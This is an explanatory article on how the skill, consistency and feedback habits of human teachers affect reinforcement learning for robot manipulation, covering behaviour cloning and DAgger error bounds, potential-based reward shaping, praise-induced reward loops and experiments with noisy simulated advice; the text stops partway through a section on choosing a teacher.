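# How the Skill and Consistency of Human Teachers Affect Reinforcement Learning

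## What do human teachers do for a learning agent, and how do they differ?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, using a numerical score, the reward, to tell good attempts from bad ones. The program is the learner, which much of the literature calls the agent. Trial and error alone can take impractically long, so human teachers often help by showing the learner how to do the task, taking over when it goes wrong, or judging what it has done. Some teachers are much better than others, and each teacher's performance varies from one minute to the next.

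### A robot arm and a power strip

In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to pick a plug off a table and push it into a power strip. At each step, the learner receives a state, which consists of images from three cameras and readings such as the gripper's speed, the forces on it and how far it is open. The learner then chooses an action, a small motion command, ten times a second. The reward is positive when the plug is in and slightly negative for every step before that. An attempt lasts at most 200 steps, or 20 seconds. The learner's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

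Most methods do this by estimating action values. The value of action $a$ in state $s$ is the total future reward to expect after taking it and following the policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\,\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, as in many robot systems. An action that leads to success in $n$ steps then has a value of about $\gamma^n$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value is 0.67 when success is 40 steps away and 0.45 when it is 80 steps away, so the action value is a count of the remaining steps on a different scale.

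The learner estimates each value from the immediate reward plus the estimated value of whatever comes next, so the effect of a success spreads backwards, step by step, to the actions that led there. The learner must first find a success by exploring, for instance by choosing a random action some fixed fraction of the time. When the task is inserting a plug, random exploration rarely succeeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks* (2019) reports that an error of 1 mm can be enough to cause consistent failure, and even a well-aligned plug needs a firm push against friction. Nearly every attempt therefore ends in the same failure, which gives the learner little basis for preferring one action over another, a problem known as sparse reward.

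An engineer could write a denser reward, with partial credit for getting close. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, found that slow, specific to each task, and sometimes not feasible at all. They used human help instead, in a system called HIL-SERL. Their robot had to press a memory card into a computer's motherboard. With no help it never succeeded. With 200 human demonstrations to learn from it succeeded 48% of the time, and with a few dozen demonstrations plus live corrections, 100%, after an hour and a half of training. (Corrections aren't always necessary. When the task was to flip an object in a pan, demonstrations alone also got to 100%.)

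HIL-SERL also reached 100% success at inserting a USB connector, but it scored zero when Luo, Wang and colleagues ran it as a baseline on their power strip. The robot, the connector and the person at the controls were all different, so we can't tell from the success rates alone how much each one mattered.

### Four kinds of guidance

The most direct help is a demonstration, in which the teacher steers the robot arm through the whole task, usually with a hand controller, while the system records states and actions. The simplest way to use the recording is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning to predict the teacher's action from the state. Learning to copy a teacher in this way is called imitation learning. Its best-known weakness, described in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021), is that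 small errors carry the learner into states the teacher never visited, where it makes larger errors, and so on. Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function under which the teacher's behaviour would score best and then trains the learner on that. HIL-SERL and ReF-HIL add the demonstrations to the pool of experience from which the learner updates its action values, so the learner can do more than copy them.

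To demonstrate a task, the teacher has to be able to do it through the robot's controls, which is harder than doing it by hand.

With corrections, the learner makes its own attempt and the teacher takes over when it goes wrong. This addresses the drift problem fairly directly, because the teacher's actions come from states that the learner actually reaches. DAgger, the standard algorithm of this family, collects the right action for those states from the teacher and retrains the learner on the growing dataset. The teacher does less of the task but has to keep watching, decide when to step in, and recover from situations that a competent person would never have got into. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) set out to compare how demanding full demonstrations and corrections are for the teacher, using the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire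 on mental and physical demand, time pressure and effort.

A teacher giving evaluative feedback watches the agent and scores what it does, often just as good or bad, without having to control it. In TAMER, an early framework for learning from such feedback, the agent builds a model of the teacher's scores and picks the action with the highest predicted score.

The last kind is preference comparison, where the teacher sees two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. A reward model then learns to predict the choices. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the total predicted rewards of the two stretches, the probability that the teacher prefers the second is

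$$P(1\succ 0)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_0}+e^{R_1}}$$

Equal totals give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The model therefore allows only for mistakes that become rare as the gap grows. It doesn't fit a bored teacher who clicks at random on one pair in five, whether the pair is easy or hard.

Zhang, Torabi and colleagues compare people who judge an agent to a sports coach, whose comments help an athlete although the coach could never perform at that level. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes a similar view, that evaluators need not know the solution so long as they can assess the result of an action and decide whether it was the right one. Deciding whether an action was right can still require knowledge of the task. Anyone can see whether a plug is in its socket, but it takes some knowledge of plugs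 and grippers to see that a slightly crooked grasp will jam the plug ten seconds later. The claim that judging is easy is therefore safer for completed attempts than for single actions partway through.

### What varies from teacher to teacher, and how to measure it

Skill is how close a teacher's actions or judgements come to the best available ones. The crude measure is the number of steps to finish. On a cable-routing task, the quickest of the 20 demonstrations that Luo, Wang and colleagues recorded took 61 steps, and in one late attempt the learner did it in 57. A finer measure grades every action. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, trained a strong reference policy for each of several simulated manipulation tasks, took its action values $Q^*$ as the standard, and used the $\gamma^n$ relation to turn values back into steps:

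$$\mathrm{Subopt}(s,a)=\frac{\log_\gamma Q^*(s,a)}{\log_\gamma Q^*(s,a^*)}=\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

Here $a^*$ is the best action and $n$ is the number of steps to the goal after taking an action. A perfect action scores 1. Actions in human demonstrations averaged 1.91, so on average they left the robot nearly twice as many steps from the goal as the best action would have. The same paper scores a whole correction by dividing the reduction in steps remaining by the number of steps the correction took. A score of 1 matches an expert's pace, and a negative score means the teacher moved the robot further from the goal.

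This measure compares a person's actions with those of another trained policy, so someone who grasps from the left where the policy grasps from the right can score badly for a sensible move. Teegavarapu and colleagues think such differences in strategy explain much of the gap between people's actions and those of the final policies. For judgements, the corresponding measure is reliability, written $C$, which is the probability that a single piece of advice is correct. Computing it requires an independent way to tell which behaviour was better, which a simulator can provide but which is often unavailable in real life.

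Consistency is how reliably a teacher gives the same signal in the same situation. It differs from skill because a teacher can push a plug in at the same wrong angle every time. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) measures consistency by grouping recorded states that lie within a small distance of each other and computing the variance of the actions in each group. If that distance is too large, a careful teacher who responds to small differences between states will look inconsistent.

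With ratings and comparisons, researchers measure agreement instead. Two people choosing at random between two options will agree about half the time, so the usual statistics correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, for example, is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. If raters agree 75% of the time and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.5. Low agreement might mean that raters are careless, or that they are careful but want different things. Showing the same person the same pair twice helps distinguish these cases.

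Human feedback also arrives late. If an agent takes ten actions a second and the teacher takes half a second to react, the teacher is scoring an action from five steps earlier, so the learner has to shift the feedback back by an assumed delay or spread it over a window of recent actions. When teachers give corrections, the timing depends on what prompts them to step in. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated arm and found that the robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but the value of the robot's state had stalled or dropped over the preceding steps. A rule based on stalled progress caught 61% of takeovers in held-out data, compared with 45% for a rule based on single bad actions. Fewer than one in five of the stalled-progress rule's alarms matched a real takeover, so much of what makes people step in is still unexplained.

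Teachers also differ in which states their guidance covers. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* estimates this from the same groups of neighbouring states. If the typical group holds a large share of all the data, the teacher kept returning to the same places. A skilled teacher can cover fewer states than a less skilled one, since someone who inserts the plug cleanly 20 times out of 20 gives no example of what to do when it tilts.

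The hardest difference to measure is what a teacher means by a signal. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists several interpretations that researchers have tried. Suppose the arm brings the plug near the socket, misses, and the teacher says "good". If that is a reward, the learner should collect as much of it as possible, perhaps by hovering near the socket forever. If it is a label on the action, it means only that the move was right. It could also be part of a teaching strategy in which silence is informative too. Another interpretation is that praise means "better than what you were doing before". *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, describes a method built on that idea, because people judge the same behaviour differently depending on whether the learner is improving. Even an explicit scale doesn't settle what a teacher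 means. In a study with eight raters, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that some participants put only one attempt into certain rating classes.

### One person over time, and doing versus teaching

Some of this variation lies within one person. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played a game in which one taught the other by text message. Teachers began by describing what to aim for and moved to plain evaluation as their partner's score rose. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) also note in *GUIDE* that people's criteria often shift during training. In a pooled dataset, two steady teachers with different habits can produce exactly the same spread of actions as one erratic teacher. A learner can handle the two steady teachers by tracking which teacher each action came from, but this doesn't help with the erratic one.

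Skill at a task also doesn't guarantee skill at teaching it. Luo, Xu and colleagues advise operators to make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and completing the task, because the learner then overestimates the value of the states it was in, and training can become unstable. A skilled operator who dislikes watching the robot fail might do exactly this. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) studied teaching ability more directly by asking 26 people to each give ten successful demonstrations that they believed would help the robot most. Because every demonstration had to succeed, much of the remaining difference between teachers lies in what they chose to show.

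### Why few studies looked at the teacher

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (2021), Taylor, Nissen and colleagues still listed as an open problem how a teacher's proficiency affects the quality of the advice. They cited earlier work in which people without a robotics background taught a robot so differently from roboticists that it changed how well some algorithms performed.

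The samples were rarely large or varied enough to show how teachers differ. Zhang, Ji and colleagues, who recruited 50 people for their own experiments, note that most earlier studies of real-time feedback used fewer than ten people, often including the system's designers, or used a trained agent instead of a person. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half tested their method on anyone but the authors, and 41% of those, or about nine studies, included non-experts.

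Researchers use programs in place of human teachers partly because a program can give advice all night for free, while each session in Muslimani and Taylor's own study took a participant an hour or more. Few machine-learning researchers are also trained to run experiments on people. Some methods assume an ideal teacher. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) lists among its limitations the assumption that the expert always knows the best corrective action and demonstrates it accurately. Replacing people with programs can also change the results. When Teegavarapu and colleagues ran the same six learning methods with different programs in place of the human, the ranking of the methods depended on which program they used.

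## Why do methods built for expert teachers fail when the teacher makes mistakes?

Behaviour cloning scores the learner only on how closely its actions match the teacher's, not on how well it does the task, so a perfect copy of a clumsy teacher gets a perfect score. Methods that use corrections or praise also depend on the teacher's competence, but less obviously. Some of them fail even with a competent teacher, because the algorithm is designed to treat the signal as something other than what the teacher means by it.

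### What a copy inherits

Write $\pi_h$ for the teacher's policy, with $h$ for human, and $d_h$ for the distribution of states that the teacher visits. The loss $\ell(s,\pi)$ is, in the simplest case, 1 if the learner's action in state $s$ differs from the teacher's and 0 if it doesn't. Behaviour cloning looks for the policy

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right]$$

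As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out, the sensible objective would average over the states that the learner itself reaches. Nobody can collect those in advance, since they depend on how the learner turns out. Cloning uses the teacher's states instead, and on long tasks this substitution gets expensive. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total cost of an attempt lasting $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the cloned learner's error rate on the teacher's states. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, had already proved that

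$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi_h)+T^2\epsilon$$

The chance that the learner slips at least once in $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$. After a slip, it can drift and go wrong on every remaining step, for a total of up to $T$ failed steps. Multiplying the two gives a bound of $T^2\epsilon$ on the expected number of extra failed steps. In a 200-step attempt, like those at the power strip, an error rate of one in a thousand allows up to 40 extra failed steps on average. At one in two hundred, the bound reaches 200, which is every step in the attempt, so it guarantees nothing.

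Most real tasks are kinder than that, but some problems do come close to the bound. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which a learner with error rate $\epsilon$ on correct inputs makes, over a whole sequence,

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12$$

mistakes on average. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that comes to about 29 mistakes, where one might have expected 1. The same formula describes a string of two symbols in which each output depends on the one before. A single mistake then makes everything after it wrong, until a second mistake happens to cancel the first.

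DAgger attacks the problem by having the teacher label the states that the learner reaches in its own attempts, round after round. (In early rounds the algorithm can also hand the controls to the teacher for some fraction of the steps, so that a hopeless first policy doesn't fill the dataset with irrelevant states.) If the loss is of a suitably well-behaved kind and the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, Ross and colleagues show that one of the resulting policies satisfies

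$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi_h)+uT\epsilon+\text{a constant}$$

$\epsilon$ is the error rate on states from the learner's own attempts, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the teacher takes over immediately after it. If the teacher can always recover within five steps, so that $u=5$, the extra cost of the 200-step attempt with one error per thousand is at most 1 plus the constant, compared with 40 for cloning.

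Both bounds start with $J(\pi_h)$, the teacher's own cost, and the remaining terms are what the learner adds. Even with $\epsilon=0$, if the teacher loses 30 points per attempt, so does the learner. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) likewise points out that when people act inconsistently or react too slowly, a faithful copy reproduces what they did, which may differ from what they meant to do.

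The teacher's skill also affects $u$. DAgger beats cloning only if the teacher can recover from the learner's mistakes. A teacher who inserts plugs well but can't correct a tilted one has a large $u$ in exactly the states where the learner needs help. In the worst case, $u$ is as large as $T$ and DAgger loses its advantage. A very poor teacher can have a $u$ near zero, because no action by the learner could make the outcome much worse. The bound is then very tight, and the learner reliably performs as badly as its teacher.

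Later theory made this dependence on recovery more precise. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without extra assumptions, no algorithm can improve on the quadratic growth, even if it can ask a perfectly consistent teacher for guidance during its own attempts. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), a recoverability assumption similar to the one above makes the growth linear again, though the constant in that bound can be large enough to cancel the improvement.

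The teacher's consistency also affects how quickly cloning errors grow. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reanalysed cloning with a logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner for giving low probability to the action the teacher took, and they did not assume that the teacher is good. If the teacher always does the same thing in the same state and follows one fixed rule throughout the task, the quadratic growth disappears. If the teacher's choices are partly random, it is unavoidable in general. A consistent but mediocre teacher can therefore be easy to copy accurately, though the learner will then be mediocre too.

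Part of the difficulty is that the error rate $\epsilon$ includes the teacher's own inconsistency. If a teacher in some state picks one action 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, a learner that always picks a single action there will disagree with the teacher at least 20% of the time, however much data it has. The learner may be doing nothing wrong, yet an $\epsilon$ of 0.2 makes both bounds useless on a long task.

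Both bounds are for discrete right-or-wrong choices. When the actions are continuous forces or speeds, small discrepancies can grow faster than the square of the time. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) bounds how far the learner's path strays from the teacher's by the mismatch between their actions, multiplied by a gain

$$\frac{L_a}{\beta}\left(e^{\beta t}-1\right)$$

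in which $L_a$ measures how strongly actions move the system and $\beta$ how quickly the system magnifies a disturbance. With $L_a=1$ and $\beta=0.5$ per second, the gain is about 22 after five seconds and about 295 after ten. The proposed remedy is to train the learner to match how the teacher's action changes as the state changes, as well as the action itself. That would presumably work less well with a shaky teacher, since taking rates of change magnifies jitter.

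### The arithmetic of repeated errors

Suppose a task has 20 steps and every one must be right. A teacher, or a learner copying one, who gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task with probability

$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$$

Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task 82% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires about 99.5% accuracy per step. Over 200 steps, 99% accuracy per step leads to success only 13% of the time. Differences in skill that an observer would hardly notice in any single action therefore become large differences in outcome.

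This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and cannot be undone. If a mistake only wastes a step, the 95% performer finishes the same task every time, in about 21 steps. Most manipulation tasks fall somewhere between these extremes, with mistakes ranging from knocking over a glass to pausing the robot arm. The error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a teacher does, because the consequences of the errors also matter.

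Fatal errors are easy to filter out. If a single slip ruins the attempt, keeping only the successful demonstrations discards 64% of what the 95% teacher recorded, and everything left is flawless. The same filter removes almost no recoverable errors. If the teacher fumbles the plug, regrasps it and inserts it, the attempt counts as a success, and the fumble goes into the training data with the same weight as everything else. Some methods therefore work on parts of a demonstration. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), for example, weights cloning by an estimated value that suppresses the local mistakes within a mixed-quality recording.

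### Two good teachers and a bad dataset

A dataset can also be bad when nobody has made a mistake. Imagine a car approaching a post in the middle of a wide road. One teacher steers 30 degrees left, the other steers 30 degrees right, and both get past safely every time. When actions are continuous, the usual cloning loss is the squared difference between the learner's action and the teacher's. To minimise it in a given state $s$, set its derivative to zero:

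$$\frac{d}{da}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(a-a_h)^2\mid s\right]=2a-2\,\mathbb{E}[a_h\mid s]=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad a=\mathbb{E}[a_h\mid s]$$

The best prediction is the average of the teachers' actions. With equal numbers of left and right turns, the average is zero degrees, so the car drives straight into the post.

More data won't keep the car from hitting the post, because driving straight at it minimises the learner's squared error. When half the examples steer 30 degrees left and half steer 30 degrees right, driving straight is always 30 degrees off, for a squared error of 900. Always going left matches half the examples but is 60 degrees off the rest, for an average of 1,800. An uneven split barely helps, since with 60% of the examples going left, the car steers 6 degrees left and probably still hits the post.

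The failure comes from combining a squared error with a policy that can output only one action. Minimising the absolute error instead gives the median, so with the 60–40 split the car would follow the majority and pass on the left. A policy that outputs a probability distribution can represent "left or right, never straight" and sample from it. However, if it samples afresh at every step, the car may start left, switch to right and keep switching in front of the post until it is far enough off-centre for the data to favour one side. To avoid this, the policy must keep to one choice for several steps or receive the teacher's identity as an input.

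Each driver's recordings, judged alone, would be rated excellent for skill. But the learner needs the recordings to show consistent actions in states it can't tell apart, and excellent drivers who have never discussed their technique can easily act differently in those states.

### When praise becomes a reward

Evaluative feedback avoids the need for a competent demonstrator, but most of the machinery of reinforcement learning expects a reward, and a person's praise may not behave like one. The classic result on adding extra rewards comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A learner has a task reward $R$, and a designer or teacher adds a shaping reward $F$ to guide it. When does the policy that is best for $R+F$ remain best for $R$ alone? Their answer is that $F$ should be the change in some score $\Phi$ that depends only on the state,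 which they call a potential:

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. Add these terms up along a path, discounting each one in the usual way, and everything in the middle cancels. All that remains is the discounted potential at the end minus the potential at the start. For a fixed policy, and so for the best one, the new action values are

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

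Every action in a state loses the same amount of value, so the ranking of actions doesn't change and the best one stays the same. Ng and his co-authors also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, extra reward of any other form can make a worse policy score highest.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, gives an example with a bicycle. The bicycle moves along a short row of positions towards a goal, losing 1 point for each ordinary step and gaining 100 for the final step into the goal. A helpful teacher adds 3 points for each ordinary step in the right direction and nothing for steps back. Moving forward now gains 2 points and moving back loses 1, so each trip forward and back gains 1 point. With no discounting and no time limit, the bicycle can always score more by making another round trip before finishing. If the teacher instead gives the positions potentials of 0,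 3, 6 and 9, a step forward earns the same 3 extra points but a step back loses them again. The round trip then loses 2 points, as it did without the teacher's rewards.

Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

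Praise for progress is harmless only if the learner receives an equal penalty for undoing that progress. People don't do this by default. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked participants to train virtual dogs to walk along a garden path into a house without trampling the flowers. Each of 24 dogs made one move on a grid of nine tiles, and the participant responded on a scale running from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to a few treats. The researchers then checked whether a dog that wanted treats could walk in a loop and end up with a net reward, based on which mixtures of scolding and praise each participant thought a dog would welcome.

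Of the 39 participants, 36 created at least one such loop. On a scale from −1 (harshest response) to +1 (kindest), walking up the path and back down through the flowerbeds earned an average net reward of 1.2. Fifteen participants mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 responded to where the dog ended up, so they praised it for stepping onto the path even when it was going the wrong way. A repeat with 80 people and different wording on the scale gave almost the same result, as did later experiments where the dogs improved or learned during the session.

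The participants mostly had the task right, and the mistake lies in how the learner interprets their feedback. Correct and consistent feedback of this sort is quite informative for a dog that takes a treat to mean "that was the right move", but it gives a faulty reward to a learner that adds up treats.

The loop does more damage the further ahead the learner looks. In Klassen's example, with the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.99, circling forever is worth about 51 points and riding straight to the goal about 103, so the bicycle rides to the goal. At 0.999, circling is worth about 501 and the goal about 106, so it keeps circling. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found this pattern with real trainers, who pressed one key to reward a simulated robot and another to punish it as it learned to cross a small maze. Performance was best at low discount factors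 and collapsed as $\gamma$ approached 1, and 86.6% of the trainers created such loops. Among the learners with high discount factors, those that did well had received the most negative feedback.

A teacher's bias towards praise can lead the agent to avoid the goal when reaching it ends the session. If feedback averages 0.2 points per step, continuing forever is worth $0.2/(1-0.99)=20$ points at a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$. The final step would have to earn more than 20 points to make reaching the goal the better choice, because the praise stops there.

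The simplest fix is to set $\gamma=0$, as TAMER does, so that only immediate approval counts and the learner gains nothing by going in loops. But the person must then convey the right action everywhere, not just the goal, so the learner won't know any part of the route that the person doesn't know. Knox and Stone also tried moving the robot back to the start when it reached the goal and letting the learner treat the whole session as one continuous task. Finishing no longer cut off future praise, and a learner with $\gamma=0.99$ succeeded. Praise caused problems again once the learner updated its values mainly for nearby states, as most practical algorithms do.

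Potential-based shaping only partly protects against bad teaching. The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same for any $\Phi$, even one from a teacher with no idea where the goal is, but it doesn't limit how long the learner takes to find that policy. A poor potential can send the learner the wrong way for a long time. Shaping also needs an underlying task reward. If $R$ is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good, and adding a potential doesn't change that.

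### When the learner has a reward of its own

A task reward changes the learner's position, because it gives the learner something to check the teacher against. Consider the standard Q-learning update, in which $\alpha$ is a step size and $r$ is the task reward:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The rule doesn't depend on who chose the action. Suppose the teacher always takes an 80-step route to the goal, although a 40-step route has a higher value. Once the learner has tried the shorter route and the values have spread back to the point where the routes split, the learner switches to the shorter one. This kind of process is how the cable-routing robot of Luo, Wang and colleagues could finish in fewer steps than its best demonstration.

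However, the learner has to try the other route. Suppose it picks one of four actions at random 5% of the time and otherwise follows what it has learned from the teacher. It then tries any particular alternative action about once in 80 visits. The learner will soon find a shortcut that begins with one unusual move, but if the benefit shows only after three unusual moves in a row, the chance of making all three is one in 512,000. A teacher's habit can therefore persist throughout training even though nothing in the reward supports it, particularly if the habit works reasonably well.

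The value estimates also have to be sound. The learner must guess the value of an untried action from similar cases, and choosing the highest of many guesses tends to select one that is too high. Suppose the teacher's action is worth 0.6 and ten untried actions are each worth 0.5, with independent estimation errors of about 0.1. The largest of those ten estimates will average about 0.65, so the learner will often replace the teacher's action with a worse one. A learner that acts in the world can correct the estimate after trying the action, but one that trains only on a fixed recording cannot, and a narrow set of demonstrations leaves it with many untried actions.

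Finally, the algorithm must allow the learner to leave the teacher behind. Many systems combine the two aims by maximising the action value minus a penalty for deviating from the teacher. Take a one-dimensional case where the value falls off as $(a-a^*)^2$ around the best action $a^*$, and the penalty is $\lambda(a-a_h)^2$. The compromise is

$$a=\frac{a^*+\lambda a_h}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=1$, the learner keeps half of the teacher's error however long it trains. The penalty helps early on, when the value estimates are poor and the teacher is the better guide, so it makes sense to shrink $\lambda$ as training goes on. The algorithms that loosen imitation differ mostly in how they decide when to do so. Praise that isn't potential-based also causes lasting error if it is never removed from the reward. Even with full exploration and perfect value estimates, the learner will settle on the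 policy that maximizes the sum of task reward and praise, rather than task reward alone.

### Random and systematic error

Whether more teaching helps depends on what kind of error the teacher makes. Suppose a person lines up a plug with an average offset of $b$ from the correct position and a random scatter of $\sigma$ around that. A learner that averages $n$ independent examples in the same situation has an expected squared error of

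$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose the offset is 2 mm and the scatter is 5 mm. The typical error (the square root of this expression) is 5.4 mm after one example, 2.2 mm after 25 and just over 2 mm after 400. By then the scatter has averaged out but the offset remains, so the learner still fails in a task where 1 mm can mean failure. The learner is also more certain of its answer. If it uses disagreement in its data as a warning sign, it would be cautious after 25 examples and much less cautious after 400.

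Discrete advice behaves similarly. Suppose a learner asks the same question several times, gets independent answers, and follows the majority.

| Number of answers | Majority is right if each answer is right 70% of the time | Majority is right if each answer is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 2% |

With two options, the 40% teacher does worse than chance. Carelessness alone is unlikely to cause this, and the teacher usually has a misconception about that particular question. A person could be right 90% of the time overall and still belong in the right-hand column for the few situations they misunderstand. A learner that uses a single figure for reliability will miss this and can misjudge how far to trust its teacher.

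Random errors in preference comparisons do fairly little harm as well. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a careful rater picks the better of two behaviours 95% of the time when their reward gap is 3. If the rater clicks at random on one pair in five, that figure drops to 86%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.8. The reward model underestimates the difference but still ranks the two behaviours correctly. If a rater always prefers the faster-looking motion, however, the reward model learns to rank behaviours by apparent speed, and more comparisons make it fit that ranking more closely.

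Random slips in demonstrations can help the learner. They take the teacher into states that a flawless operator would never visit, and the recording then includes the recovery. That recovery may be the only evidence the learner gets about what to do in those states, and the slips tend to average out if it sees enough examples from similar states. Slips help only when the teacher can recover from them, and they stop helping once they start to end the attempt.

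Adding teachers can turn systematic error into random error. If each person has a fixed offset, and the offsets scatter around zero with a typical size of 2 mm, then 20 people giving 20 examples each will leave an error of about 0.5 mm, compared with 2 mm for 400 examples from one person. This works only if the teachers' examples are scattered around a shared right answer. If the teachers use different strategies, pooling their examples recreates the problem of the car and the post. Adding teachers also doesn't help when most of them share a bias. Nearly all of the dog trainers built loops into their feedback, so averaging over more of them would give a more precise estimate of a reward that still favors the dog staying out of the house.

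## How much wrong advice can a learner absorb?

Random errors average out eventually, but in the meantime the learner acts on some of them, and each one can waste an attempt. To measure this effect, researchers usually replace the human teacher with a simulated one, a program that knows the right answer and gives a wrong one at a rate they choose. They can then change the error rate while keeping the task, the learner and the amount of advice the same, which nobody can do with a human teacher.

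### Advice on wiping a table

In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) did this with a simulated robot arm that has to wipe both halves of a table. A cup stands on one half, so the robot must put down its sponge to move the cup. It has seven actions (pick up, put down, go left, go right, go home, wipe and abort), and the task has 53 states. The robot earns 1 point for finishing and loses 0.01 points for each ordinary step. It loses a full point for some mistakes, such as trying to pick up the cup while holding the sponge, and these also end the attempt.

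The learner used SARSA, which works like Q-learning except that it updates each value from the action the learner takes next instead of the best one available.

The teacher was another program that had already learned the task alone. On about a quarter of the steps, it advised an action, and the learner took that action instead of its own choice. Cruz and colleagues use "consistency" to mean the probability that the advice is right. This is the same quantity as reliability, $C$, since a teacher who always gave the same wrong answer would score zero.

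The results at each setting are averages over 100 learners. At $C=0.75$, learners did not do significantly better than learners without a teacher, and at 0.8 they did about as well as those learning alone. At 0.95 they did about as well as learners with perfect advice. Nearly all the benefit of a teacher therefore appeared as the teacher's error rate fell from one in five to one in twenty.

That seems like a lot of damage from 20% wrong advice, particularly when the teacher is silent most of the time. But by the rules of the task, even the quickest route takes 13 actions. If the teacher speaks on 25% of steps and is wrong 20% of the time, 5% of all steps are wrong advice, and the chance of getting through 13 steps without any is

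$$(1-0.25\times0.2)^{13}\approx 0.51$$

At $C=0.95$ it is 0.85. Some wrong advice ends the attempt. SARSA also lowers the value of a good action whenever a wrongly advised one follows it.

Cruz and colleagues measured reward while the teacher was still giving advice, so their curves reflect both what the learner knew and what the teacher made it do. Taylor and colleagues point out that the optimal policy doesn't change as long as the advice eventually stops. Some of the loss in reward at $C=0.8$ might have disappeared once the advice stopped.

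Cruz and colleagues also varied the learner's obedience, $O$, which is the probability that it follows a piece of advice. With perfect advice, learners that followed only a quarter of it still did much better than learners without a teacher. These less obedient learners also did better than fully obedient ones when the advice was unreliable. But lower obedience doesn't make a learner more selective, since it ignores right and wrong advice at the same rate. If the teacher gives advice on a fraction $L$ of steps, the learner follows advice on a fraction $L\times O$ of steps, so lowering obedience has the same effect as having the teacher give advice less often. Cruz and colleagues suggest letting obedience fall as the learner gains experience and rise again when it enters unfamiliar situations.

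Giving more advice did not make up for unreliable advice. When Cruz and colleagues raised the amount of advice ($L$) from 0.25 to 1, results changed little at most levels of reliability ($C$), and at $C=0.75$ the reward tended to fall slightly.

### Why the best performer wasn't the best teacher

To choose a teacher, Cruz and colleagues had 100 programs learn the task alone for 3,000 attempts each. The task has a shorter and a longer solution. Some programs settled on one solution, and others, which the paper calls polymaths, used both about equally. The table shows one example of each.

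| Program | Average visits per state | Standard deviation across states | Average reward per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the short route | 1,121 | 1,571 | 0.111 |
| Specialist in the long route | 1,561 | 1,629 | −0.178 |
| Polymath | 1,308 | 948 | −0.004 |

(The rewards include all the failures of early training, so a score near zero doesn't mean that the polymath couldn't do the task.)

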